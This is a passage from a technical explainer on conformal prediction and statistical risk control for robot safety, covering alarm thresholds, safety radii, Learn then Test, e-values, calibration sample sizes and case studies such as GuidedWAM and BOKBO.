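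They also found that calibrating on whole runs instead of single moments makes a large difference. A run counts as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any moment, so setting the threshold separately for each moment allows far too many alarms over a whole run. The alternative is to calibrate on one number per run, the largest amount by which its score exceeds the usual score at that stage of the task. With OpenVLA and the camera-based score alone, this raised the average of two rates, the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, from 62% to 74%. It also delayed the first alarm in failed runs, from an average of 15% of the way through to 45%.

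### A safety radius around a predicted path

Robots that plan their own routes can use the same method to decide how far to stay from people. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built a planner that avoids calibrated regions around pedestrians' predicted paths, and tested it at a busy intersection in a driving simulator. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a simple version in which each region is a circle of fixed radius that moves along the predicted path.

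To find the radius, the engineers compare predicted paths with recorded ones. The score of a path is the largest prediction error at any time along it,

s = max over t of ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖,

where ŷₜ is the pedestrian's predicted position at time t and yₜ the actual position. The radius r is the k-th smallest score. A new pedestrian then stays within r of the predicted position for the whole path with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the engineers have 99 recorded paths and α = 0.05. The rank is k = 95, so r is the fifth-largest score, say 0.8 m. If the robot must never come within 0.5 m of anyone, it plans to stay at least 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 m from the predicted position at every moment. Whenever the prediction error is below 0.8 m, the actual distance is at least 0.5 m.

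If the engineers score each path by its largest error, they need at least 19 recorded paths to obtain a finite radius with at most a 5% chance that the error exceeds it anywhere on the path. If they instead calibrated a separate radius for each of 20 time steps, with a 5% chance of exceeding it at each, the chances could add up to 100% over the path. They could keep the total to 5% by allowing 0.25% at each step, but they would then need at least 399 recorded paths to obtain any finite radius.

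Using a single radius for the whole path keeps the robot too far away from people whose next step it can predict well. Predictions usually get worse further into the future, so errors in the last second or two determine the radius. Dividing each error by the typical error that far ahead would help, if the engineers estimate the typical errors on separate data. Liu, Qing and colleagues scale their risk scores in a similar way.

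Large regions can also leave the planner without any permitted route, which makes the guarantee useless to it. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) compares two ways of building the regions, using 2,610 pedestrian paths. Of 1,000 test paths, 984 stayed inside the regions of Lindemann and colleagues and 973 stayed inside the newer, tighter ones. In one example, the newer planner found a safe route to its target, while the comparison planner ruled out the target because a pedestrian was nearby. The 11 extra paths inside the older regions were therefore a sign of needless caution. Both methods assume that people walk as they did in the recordings, but they may not if they react to the robot.

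### Losses that come in degrees

A miss either happens or it doesn't, but many losses have values in between. The engineers might care about the share of a crossing that the robot spends too close to a pedestrian, or the share of people in a scene that it fails to detect. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as λ rises. Their rule chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

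n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases. In other words, the engineers add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and require the average of all n + 1 losses to be at most α. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If no λ passes, they use the most cautious setting, whose loss must itself be at most α in every case for the guarantee to hold.

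With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as the ranked scores. For 30 scenes and α = 0.05, the total calibration loss can be at most 31 × 0.05 − 1 = 0.55, so no misses are allowed and λ must reach the highest score. A loss with intermediate values can allow a partial failure. If the robot spent half of one crossing too close to a pedestrian and kept its distance in the other 29, the total would be 0.5 and the setting would pass.

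The proof compares the chosen setting λ̂ with λ′, the setting the engineers would choose if they knew the loss on the new case. That setting is the smallest λ at which the average of the n + 1 actual losses is at most α. Since the new case's loss cannot exceed B, λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. The order of the n + 1 cases does not affect λ′, so by exchangeability the expected loss of the new case at λ′ is at most α. A more cautious setting never raises the loss, so the same limit holds at λ̂.

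Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images and text, not on robots. In one test, the loss was the share of diseased tissue that a model failed to mark in a medical image. The test used 1,000 calibration images and a loss limit of 10%. The average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, so the rule was only slightly stricter than necessary. This guarantee is also marginal, and the loss had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across splits.

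The condition that the loss never rises often fails for robots. A delivery robot with a very large margin may stop halfway across a road for a distant pedestrian and be hit by a cyclist. A very high guidance strength may also make a planner's movements less safe. The last step of the proof then fails, because the more cautious λ̂ may have a higher loss than λ′. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, however low α is.

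Their counterexample relies on luck. Suppose that each of 100 settings fails in a random 10% of cases, independently of the other settings, and that one more setting never fails because it keeps the robot still. With 30 calibration cases and α = 0.05, a setting passes only if it has no failures. Each of the 100 settings has a 4% chance of this, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of them passes. The engineers then choose a setting that had no failures in calibration but fails 10% of the time, twice the tolerated risk. Neighbouring settings of a real robot behave more alike than this, which makes such luck rarer but does not rule it out.

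One way to restore the guarantee is to replace a case's loss at each setting with its worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which can never rise with λ. But the engineers then have to run every case at all the more cautious settings, and if the most cautious ones have high losses, every other setting is assigned high losses too. Two recent papers weaken the condition instead. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) requires stability, which roughly means that adding the new case to the calibration set would hardly change the loss of the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows any loss with an upper limit and calculates how far the risk may exceed α. Learn then Test does not need the condition because it tests each setting separately.

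## Choosing among several settings without being misled by chance

The setting with the fewest failures on a calibration set may have done well partly by chance, and the effect of chance grows as engineers try more settings.

### How large the bias can be

Suppose a delivery robot has 20 candidate settings and would collide in 10% of runs with any of them. The engineers give each setting 20 runs. The chance that a particular setting gets through its 20 runs without a collision is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 settings does so is

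1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)²⁰ ≈ 92.5%.

The engineers will therefore nearly always find at least one setting with a perfect record, and on average more than two. Whichever they choose, the robot will collide in one run in ten. They recorded every collision correctly, but they chose the setting for its good record, so that record underestimates the risk, an error statisticians call selection bias.

Extra runs reduce the bias only slowly. With 200 runs per setting, the best of the 20 would show about 12 collisions on average, or 6%. With 2,000 runs per setting, it would show about 8.7%, still below the true 10%.

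The calculation changes if the engineers test every setting on the same scenes, as they easily can in a simulator. If the robot collided in exactly the same scenes under all 20 settings, the engineers would in effect be testing one setting, and the chance of a perfect record would drop to 12%. Real settings usually fall between this case and full independence. Suppose half of each setting's collisions happen in scenes so difficult that every setting fails, and the other half happen independently. The chance of at least one perfect record is then 36%.

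Testing every setting on the same 20 scenes also makes the comparison fairer, because no setting gets an easier set than another. But if those scenes happen to be easy, all the settings will look safer than they are, and comparing them will not reveal this.

### Testing every candidate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced *Learn then Test*, a five-step procedure that treats each setting as too dangerous until the calibration data give strong evidence that it is not.

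1. The engineers fix a list of K candidate settings before they look at the calibration results.
2. For each candidate λ, they adopt the null hypothesis that its risk is too high, R(λ) > α.
3. They run each candidate on the n calibration cases and compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the risk were exactly α.
4. They keep the candidates whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of tests.
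5. They use whichever of the remaining candidates they like best. If none remains, they certify nothing.

*Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) compares testing several settings to an online shop testing many changes to its website at once. The shop keeps its current design unless the data favour a new one, and it limits the chance of wrongly adopting even one change. For a robot, the equivalent mistake is to pass a setting whose risk is above α, and the correction keeps the chance of any such mistake below δ.

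If each run either fails or succeeds, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution:

p = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ).

Here k is the number of failures, and Bin(n, α) is the number that would occur in n independent runs with a risk of α. The last column of the earlier table of 50 crossings contains p-values of this kind. A p-value is valid if, when the true risk is above α, it falls at or below any given level u with probability at most u.

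For losses that come in degrees, engineers can use Hoeffding's bound, which in its simplest form gives

p = exp( −2n(α − R̂)² )

whenever the average loss R̂ is below α. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, but it is weak when α is small. With 200 cases and α = 0.05, even an average loss of zero gives p = 0.37, whereas the exact binomial gives 0.00004. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter bound, which combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's with one by Bentkus. For four failures in 200 runs it gives about 0.07, compared with 0.026 for the exact calculation, so engineers should use the exact binomial when the loss is a plain yes or no.

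The method assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one source, which is slightly stronger than assuming exchangeability. In return, the guarantee is calibration-conditional, meaning that it holds with high probability for the calibration set actually drawn, not only on average across possible sets.

### Five stopping distances

Suppose the engineers have improved the delivery robot's prediction model and now compare five distances at which the robot stops for a pedestrian. They test all five in the same 200 scenes, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The results are again invented.

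| Stopping distance λ | Collisions in 200 scenes | p-value | Needless stops per run | Passes Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.01) | Passes in fixed order (p ≤ 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 14 | 0.92 | 0.4 | No | Not tested |
| 1.5 m | 9 | 0.45 | 0.7 | No | No; testing stops |
| 2.0 m | 4 | 0.026 | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| 2.5 m | 2 | 0.002 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 m | 1 | 0.0004 | 3.8 | Yes | Yes |

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the error probability δ by the number of candidates K. With five candidates, a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only 2.5 m and 3.0 m pass. Each dangerous setting passes with probability at most δ/K, and there are at most K of them, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. This holds however closely the results are related, which matters here because all five settings were tested in the same scenes.

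The engineers can avoid dividing δ if they fix the order of the tests beforehand. They start with the most cautious setting, test each one at the full δ of 0.05, and stop at the first that fails. The distances of 3.0 m, 2.5 m and 2.0 m pass, and testing stops when 1.5 m fails. The engineers can accept a setting whose risk is above α only if the first such setting in the order passes, because testing stops if it fails. That setting passes with probability at most δ, so no correction is needed.

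The guarantee covers all the survivors at once, so the engineers are free to pick 2.0 m because it causes the fewest needless stops, and they can count those stops in the same 200 scenes. Without the fixed order they would have had to accept 2.5 m and nearly twice as many needless stops. (Their estimate of 1.2 stops per run may itself be slightly optimistic, since they chose the setting partly for it, but the limit on collisions still holds.)

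Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a weaker standard, which limits the expected share of dangerous settings among those that pass. It lets more settings pass, but it suits a robot poorly. The robot will use only one setting, and engineers who want few needless stops tend to pick the least cautious one that passed, which is the most likely to be dangerous.

Bonferroni's correction becomes very strict when the list is long. With 1,000 candidates and the same 200 scenes, the p-value would have to be at most 0.00005, and only a setting with no collisions could pass. Engineers can compensate by adding cases, but shortening the list or testing the candidates in a sensible order takes much less effort.

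### What happens when the order is wrong

Any testing order gives a valid guarantee if the engineers fix it without looking at the calibration results, but a bad order may prevent them from certifying any setting. If the robot's long stops in the road had caused enough accidents with cyclists to bring the total at the 3.0 m setting to six collisions, the p-value for that setting would have been 0.12. The engineers would then have stopped at the first test with no setting certified.

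One precaution is to start testing at several points in the order and divide δ among them. With two starting points, each test in the example would use a level of 0.025. The engineers could then no longer accept the 2.0 m setting, because its p-value of 0.026 is just above that level.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible method, sequential graphical testing. The engineers give each setting a share of δ and decide in advance where that share goes if the setting passes. In the example, each distance could start with 0.01, and any distance that passed would transfer its accumulated share to the next shorter one. The engineers would test 3.0 m at 0.01, 2.5 m at 0.02 and 2.0 m at 0.03, and all three would pass. If there were six collisions at 3.0 m, that setting would fail, but the engineers could still certify 2.5 m at its original 0.01.

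These methods can work with very long lists of settings. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 calibration images to choose two thresholds for an image classifier from a grid of about a million pairs. One threshold determined when the classifier rejected an image as unfamiliar, and the other determined how many possible labels it gave. With δ = 10%, the chosen pair exceeded a limit in about 10% of the repetitions, so the correction made the choice barely more cautious than necessary. Few robot developers have 8,000 independent cases, but the experiment shows that a long list need not make the result overcautious if neighbouring settings give similar results.

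Another example from Angelopoulos and colleagues is relevant to robots that could meet a limit simply by declining most missions. They limit the error rate among the cases that a classifier accepts, compute the p-value from those cases alone, and exclude any threshold at which the classifier accepts fewer than 25 cases. Suppose a robot accepts 120 of 200 missions and fails in two. The p-value for a 5% limit is 0.058, so the setting does not pass. Counting the 80 declined missions as successes would have given a p-value of 0.002.

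### Several risks at once

Designers often have more than one limit. The delivery robot might be allowed to collide in at most 5% of runs and arrive late in at most 20%. The null hypothesis is that the setting breaks at least one limit. The engineers compute a p-value for each limit and use the larger of the two. If a stopping distance has a p-value of 0.002 for collisions and 0.03 for late arrivals, its combined p-value is 0.03. This is valid because the combined p-value is low only when both p-values are low, and a setting that breaks a limit is unlikely to have a low p-value for that limit.

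The engineers also have to test interacting settings together. Simeone, Park and Zecchin warn that in wireless networks, separately calibrated programs may conflict when they run at the same time, and then their guarantees no longer hold in practice. A robot with an alarm threshold and a guidance strength could have the same problem. Five values of each setting give 25 candidate combinations.

With two limits or two parameters, there is often no obvious order from most to least cautious. For example, a longer stopping distance reduces collisions but makes the robot late more often. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, find an order from the data. They split the calibration set in two. They use the first part to find the candidates on the Pareto frontier, those that no other candidate beats in every respect, and sort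 them by combined p-value, lowest first. They then test the candidates in that order on the second part and stop at the first failure. From the candidates that pass, they choose the one that does best on whatever they set no limit for, such as the amount of computation.

Pareto testing was tried on a language model that classifies text. Three thresholds controlled how much of the model's computation to skip, and the aim was to skip as much as possible without losing more than a set amount of accuracy. Among the methods with a guarantee, the configurations chosen by Pareto testing used the least computation on all five classification tasks. The experiment also tested choosing, with no correction, the configuration that used the least computation while meeting the limit on the calibration data. In 100 random splits of one task, the accuracy loss from this method exceeded the limit more often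 than the permitted 10%.

The grid had 6,480 configurations, and running each in 200 scenes would take a robot about 1.3 million rollouts. Robot developers would therefore need a second version of the method, in which an optimisation program selects which configurations to try. That version gave reasonable results after 50 configurations.

Splitting a small data set leaves fewer scenes for testing, which makes it harder for a setting to pass. If the engineers of the delivery robot kept 100 of their 200 scenes for the test, a stopping distance of 2.0 m would probably lead to about two collisions in those scenes. The p-value would then be 0.12, and the setting would fail. When the engineers can already put the settings in a good order by common sense, as they can for a single stopping distance, they do better to use all 200 scenes for testing.

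### Stopping early or carrying on

The p-values so far are valid only if the engineers decide the number of scenes in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and are tempted to stop when the results look good. Suppose the engineers test a setting whose true risk is just above 5%, recompute the p-value after every scene, and stop as soon as it is at or below 0.05. They could first stop after 59 scenes without a collision, then after 93 scenes with one, and so on. Over 200 scenes, they would certify this dangerous setting about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

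E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, scene after scene, that the setting is safe. For a limit of 5%, the engineers could multiply the e-value by 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.042 after every scene without a collision and by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 after every collision. If the true risk is 5%, the expected factor is

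0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1,

and if the risk is higher, the expected factor is below 1. The gambler therefore cannot expect to profit from a dangerous setting. The chance that the e-value ever reaches 1/δ = 20 is at most δ, or 5%, no matter how many scenes the engineers run or how often they look.

With this rule, the engineers can certify a setting after 73 scenes with no collisions or 113 scenes with one collision. An exact test would need only 59 or 93 scenes, but they would have to guess the right number beforehand. For a setting with a true risk of 1%, the e-value reaches 20 after about 120 scenes on average. A fixed plan of 200 scenes would pass that setting 95% of the time, so checking results as they go would save about 80 scenes on average.

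In the worked example, the e-value for 2.0 m would be about 5 after 200 scenes with four collisions, which is too low to certify the setting. But the engineers could continue testing, and another 33 scenes without a collision would bring it to 20. They could also stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee. If they had planned an ordinary test with 200 scenes and narrowly failed it, they could not add 33 more and test again at the same level.

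With several candidates, the engineers can test them in a fixed order at a target of 20, or raise the target to K/δ, which is 100 for five candidates. They can also decide after each scene which candidate to run next. This would suit real robots well, because the engineers could stop running a setting after several early collisions. Farzaneh and Simeone present such adaptive methods as a way to use fewer labelled cases, and also cover machine-generated labels. Their examples come from image classification, wireless scheduling and prompt writing for language models, but not from robotics, where a run may cost far more and successive runs on one machine may not be independent.

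### A guidance strength chosen on its own benchmark

Su, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) faced the selection problem in *GuidedWAM* with three published driving models. Each is a world action model, a single network that generates both a plan for the car and a prediction of what its cameras will see. Su and colleagues left the networks unchanged but pushed the plan away from the edge of the road as it was being generated, only when a corner of the car would come within half a metre of the edge.

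Su and colleagues tested five guidance strengths on each model, using a difficult part of the driving benchmark NAVSIM v2 with 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones. The benchmark has no separate validation scenes for choosing settings. The useful range of strengths was narrow. DriveWAM improved at strengths from 1 to 4, but at 6 it did worse than without guidance. SimWAM and DriveLaW improved between 0.01 and 0.10 and dropped sharply at 0.20, where DriveLaW scored four points lower than without guidance.

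The best strength was 4 for DriveWAM and 0.05 for the other two. Only part of this difference comes from the scale of each model's internal numbers. Measured against the model's own output, the best push was about 45% for DriveWAM and 1.4% for the others. A strength that works on one model is therefore a poor guide to what will work on another. It may also work less well on the same model if the push is applied differently. DriveWAM's score fell from 37.7 to 31.2 when Su and colleagues spread the push evenly over all the steps that generate a plan, instead of concentrating it in the middle ones.

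They used cross-fitting to check how much they had gained from choosing settings on the test scenes. They split the 450 real scenes in half, keeping each synthetic scene with the real one it came from. They chose the strength and the margin to the road edge on one half and measured the score on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two scores.

| Model | Score without guidance | Best strength | Score when chosen on all scenes | Cross-fitted score |
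|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW | 30.0 | 0.05 | 34.1 | 33.5 |
| DriveWAM | 35.9 | 4 | 38.2 | 37.7 |
| SimWAM | 37.8 | 0.05 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Most of the improvement remains after cross-fitting, which removes 0.6 of DriveLaW's 4.1 points and 0.5 of DriveWAM's 2.3, and leaves SimWAM's score unchanged. Selection bias may not explain the whole loss, because a setting chosen on half the scenes is also likely to be slightly worse. Su and colleagues also report 95% intervals for the gain that lie entirely above zero for all three models. But they used the full set of scenes both to choose the best setting and to compute the intervals, so the intervals do not account for the selection.

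The cross-fitted scores are good evidence that the guidance improves the benchmark score, but not that it makes the car safer in traffic. The benchmark score combines collisions with staying on the road, driving direction, traffic lights, progress, comfort and other measures, and nearly all the improvement came from staying on the road. For DriveLaW, the road-edge measure rose from 88.4 to 94.9 in the real scenes, while the collision measure fell from 97.1 to 96.6. On every model the collision measure stayed within a point of its original value, and Su and colleagues state that the guidance does not prevent collisions. They also scored the plans without letting the car drive on and react to the consequences.

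To get a certificate for this system, engineers would need to replace the score with a yes-or-no loss, such as whether the plan leaves the road. They could not then set a low limit on that loss, because the plans left the road in 18% to 23% of the synthetic scenes even when Su and colleagues gave the guidance exact road edges. Without guidance, the plans left the road in 19% to 26% of the scenes.

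The engineers would also have trouble ordering the tests. They can test stopping distances starting from the cautious end, but guidance strength has no cautious end because the plans break down at high values. They would have to start in the middle of the range, at a strength that had done well on separate scenes.

### Using one calibration set twice

People who tune and certify on the same cases often argue that the bias is small in practice. This argument is tempting when the set is small, because setting cases aside for tuning leaves fewer for certification. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few direct comparisons. It describes a conformal method that gives a range for each prediction and adapts the range's width to the type of case. Two tuning values control how quickly the width can change between types.

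The theory behind the method treats the two values as fixed. Liu, Jung and colleagues used simulated data to compare choosing them by cross-validation on the calibration set itself with choosing them on a separate part of the data. They aimed for ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. Reusing the calibration set slightly overestimated this share, but they found that the two approaches differed only marginally overall. They recommend a separate set when there is enough data, but argue that an extra split can make the results much more variable when the sample is small.

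Their result is reassuring for methods like theirs, but it doesn't apply to every safety parameter. They used cross-validation to choose the two values for how well they fitted the scores in general, then set the width of the ranges in a separate conformal step, which corrects much of the error that a poor or lucky choice would cause. If engineers choose a stopping distance because it had the fewest collisions, no later step corrects the choice, and the result can be as wrong as in the example of the 20 equally dangerous settings.

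A small bias also matters more when the limit is low. In the simulations of Liu, Jung and colleagues, each of the 50 runs had 300 calibration points and 100 test points. Even if all 5,000 test results were independent, the measured share would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a bias of half a point could go undetected. That would hardly matter for ranges that may miss 10% of the time, but a robot with a tolerated risk of 1% would have a true risk of 1.5%.

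Learn then Test permits some reuse of the calibration cases without assuming that the resulting bias is small. The engineers may use the same cases to choose among the settings that pass, because the guarantee covers every one of them. They may not use those cases to draw up or order the list of candidates, change the definition of a collision, or raise α after a disappointing result. In the worked example, if they decide to try 1.8 m after seeing that 2.0 m passes and 1.5 m does not, they need fresh scenes to test it. The correction must also count every candidate they ran on the calibration cases, including any they dropped after a brief look at the robot's behaviour and never recorded.

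## How many calibration cases a claim needs

The delivery robot's engineers may want an alarm threshold that misses, on average, at most a share α of dangerous scenes. They may instead want a certificate that one setting, fixed in advance, has a risk of at most α, or the same certificate for whichever of 20 candidate settings they choose. These claims need very different numbers of calibration cases. The table gives the minimum for each, with an error probability δ of 5% for the certificates.

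| Claim | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold with an average guarantee | 19 | 99 | 999 |
| Certificate for one fixed setting, no failures | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| The same certificate with one failure | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| The same certificate with two failures | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| Certificate for one of 20 candidates, no failures | 117 | 597 | 5,989 |

The top row counts dangerous scenes and the other rows count complete runs of a setting. All the cases must be independent.

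### Where the 59 runs come from

If the true risk of a setting is α or more, each run succeeds with probability at most 1 − α, and n independent runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. The engineers can certify the setting after n perfect runs if this probability is no higher than δ:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With both α and δ at 5%, the claim needs at least 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4 runs, which rounds up to 59. If δ stays at 5% and α is small, the number of runs needed is close to 3/α, which statisticians call the rule of three.

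Under this formula, lowering the tolerated risk adds many more cases than lowering the error probability by the same factor. Cutting the error probability from 5% to 1% raises the count from 59 to 90, but cutting the tolerated risk from 5% to 1% raises it to 299. Testing more candidates also adds relatively few cases. With 20 candidates, Bonferroni's correction cuts the error probability of each test from 5% to 0.25%, which only doubles the count.

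The minimum of 59 runs without a failure is a poor plan, however, because good settings often fail it. A setting with a true risk of 1% passes only 55% of the time. If the engineers plan 93 runs and accept at most one failure, the same setting passes 76% of the time, and with 124 runs and at most two failures it passes 87% of the time. They have to choose the plan beforehand or use a sequential test.

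### What 30 scenes leave to chance

The robot's alarm needed only 30 dangerous scenes for its 5% limit on misses because that limit holds only on average over calibration sets. A certificate for the same limit needs 59 scenes.

Angelopoulos and Bates show how far a single calibration set can stray from that average. If the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal, the share of new dangerous scenes that the alarm catches follows

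Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. Here l is the position of the threshold counted from the highest score. For n = 30 and α = 0.05, l is 1 and the distribution is Beta(30, 1).

The Beta distribution gives a 21% chance that the miss rate is above 5% and a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that it is above 10%. If some scores are equal, the distribution is a lower bound on the share that the alarm catches, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

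A larger calibration set helps less than one might expect.

| Dangerous scenes | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% | 38% | 14% |
| 30 | Highest score | 3.2% | 21% | 4% |
| 59 | Third-highest | 5.0% | 43% | 6% |
| 199 | 10th-highest | 5.0% | 46% | 0.4% |
| 999 | 50th-highest | 5.0% | 48% | Below 0.001% |

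With 999 scenes, the miss rate still exceeds 5% nearly half the time, because conformal calibration uses the extra scenes to reduce false alarms, lowering the threshold until the average miss rate is back at 5%. The extra scenes do make large errors rare, and a miss rate of 10% becomes practically impossible.

Marques F. (2023) calculated in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* how many calibration cases keep the true miss rate close to the target. For a 5% target, 29 cases keep it within five percentage points with 95% probability, which still allows a miss rate of up to 10%, twice the target. Keeping it within one point takes 1,806 cases, and within half a point 7,278. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which at a 10% target typically gives a true rate between 8% and 12%.

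The same theory covers a limited number of future scenes. If the robot's threshold is the highest of 30 calibration scores and it meets 30 new dangerous scenes, the highest of all 60 scores is equally likely to come from any of the 60 scenes. The chance that the alarm catches all 30 new scenes is therefore exactly 30/60, or 50%. For a fleet that meets 1,000 new dangerous scenes, the chance of catching them all is 30/1,030, or about 3%.

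Engineers who want a guarantee for their own calibration set can choose a more cautious rank for the threshold. The rule in Hulsman (2022), *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, is to find the largest number of misses j for which P(Bin(n, α) ≤ j) ≤ δ, and set the threshold so that exactly j calibration scores lie above it. With 59 to 92 scenes, j is 0, so the threshold is the highest score. It can be the second-highest score from 93 scenes and the third-highest from 124. Hulsman also shows that Learn then Test gives the same threshold when the loss is binary, so switching to it would not reduce the number of scenes needed.

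### The same rule in reactor safety

This way of setting limits is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman traces it to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who worked out in 1941 how many observations a tolerance interval requires. A tolerance interval is a range that contains a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. For example, with 59 observations, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population lies below the highest one.

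Nuclear engineers use this rule for computer models of reactor accidents. They draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the model 59 times and take the worst result, such as the highest fuel temperature, as their limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this limit tends to be substantially higher than the true 95th percentile and can be too cautious. Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found in simulations that the limit also varies between sets of 59 runs by as much as the uncertainty engineers are trying to measure. Lee therefore recommends doing more runs and taking a lower-ranked result as the limit. Some Korean safety models use the third-highest result of 124 runs, which gives the same guarantee.

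The robot's engineers face the same choice. With 59 dangerous scenes, a single scene of a child running out from behind a van could determine the threshold and cause false alarms in half of all safe scenes. With 124, it would take three such scenes to have that effect. The average miss rate would rise from 1/60 (1.7%) to 3/125 (2.4%), closer to the 5% the engineers are willing to accept, and false alarms would become rarer.

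### How much a loose bound costs

The counts in the first table come from the exact binomial distribution. The simple form of Hoeffding's bound requires far more runs. It sets the upper limit on the risk at the average loss plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 8.7 percentage points.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit from Hoeffding's bound | Exact upper limit |
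|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 14% |
| 59 | 16% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 12% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 5.0% | 0.5% |

An engineer who uses the simple bound needs at least 600 runs to certify any setting at a 5% limit, even if the robot never fails, which is ten times the exact count. The ratio grows as the limit α falls, because the number of runs needed is proportional to 1/α² under the simple bound but only to 1/α under the exact calculation. At a 1% limit, the simple bound requires 14,979 runs and the exact calculation 299.

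The simple bound is weak because it has to hold for losses that vary as much as a coin toss. Rare failures vary much less. If a robot fails in 5% of runs, the variance of its loss is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. Learn then Test uses a sharper version of the bound that takes this into account. When every loss is zero, it gives exactly (1 − α)ⁿ, so 59 runs are enough for a limit of 5%, even if losses can fall between 0 and 1. With the same limit and an average loss of 1%, the sharper version needs 122 runs and the simple one 937. Engineers whose calibration set seems too small should check which bound they used before they collect more data.

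### A separate guarantee for each kind of weather

A robot can meet an overall risk limit and still fail nearly every time in one group of scenes. If 1% of scenes are foggy and the robot collides in all of them but in no others, its overall risk is 1%. A test with 200 scenes and a 5% limit would pass this robot 95% of the time, and the pass would be correct because the overall risk is below 5%.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe the standard remedy of calibrating separately for each group. The robot then uses the threshold for the group it is in, so it has to recognise that group while running. Every group also needs the full number of cases. Four types of weather and five types of road make 20 groups, so the engineers would need 20 × 19 = 380 dangerous scenes for finite thresholds at a 5% limit, or 20 × 59 = 1,180 perfect runs for 20 separate certificates. If they want 95% confidence in all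 20 certificates together, each group needs 117 runs, or 2,340 in total.

The engineers should also collect scenes from each group deliberately. If fog makes up 2% of scenes and they record at random, they will need about 2,950 scenes to get 59 foggy ones. They can instead record on foggy days, because each group's guarantee does not depend on the proportions between groups. To estimate the overall risk from such a set, they would have to weight each group by how often it occurs in use.

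Angelopoulos and Bates note that a guarantee for every individual scene is impossible in general without further assumptions, so dividing the scenes more finely will not produce one. Engineers therefore have to choose a few groups of scenes that they suspect differ in risk, and accept that the risk may still vary within each group.

### What BOKBO measured

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint based entirely on simulation, is one of the few robotics papers to vary the amount of data. At each decision, a robot arm's control model generates several candidate movements (eight in the main experiments) by adding random noise to one movement, and another program picks the best. BOKBO adds a safety parameter, a threshold on estimated danger. If a learned predictor's estimate for the chosen movement exceeds the threshold, the arm does not move.

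A movement counts as a violation if it causes too much contact force. Singh and colleagues first used a 50-newton limit for every task, but experts exceeded it in 92% of their demonstrations of handling the butter, and 45% of the robot's movements counted as violations. They then set a separate limit for each task, 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the experts' peak forces, with a minimum of 50 newtons. This reduced the violation rate to 8.6% without changing how the robot moved.

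Singh and colleagues report results for 5 to 50 demonstrations per task. They used the demonstrations only to set the force limits, so these numbers are not calibration set sizes. They repeatedly split the robot's decisions at random into training, calibration and test parts, and measured how often the violation rate among executed movements stayed at or below 5%.

| Demonstrations per task | Average difference in estimated expert force from the 50-demonstration value | Share of random splits that met the 5% limit |
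|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 61% |
| 10 | 15% | 79% |
| 25 | 8% | 85% |
| 50 | – | 86% |

The paper concludes that 25 demonstrations are enough. That seems reasonable for these ten tasks, since doubling the number gained only one percentage point. Oddly, the estimated forces were higher with five demonstrations than with 50 for every task listed, even though a small sample would usually miss the largest forces and give a lower estimate.

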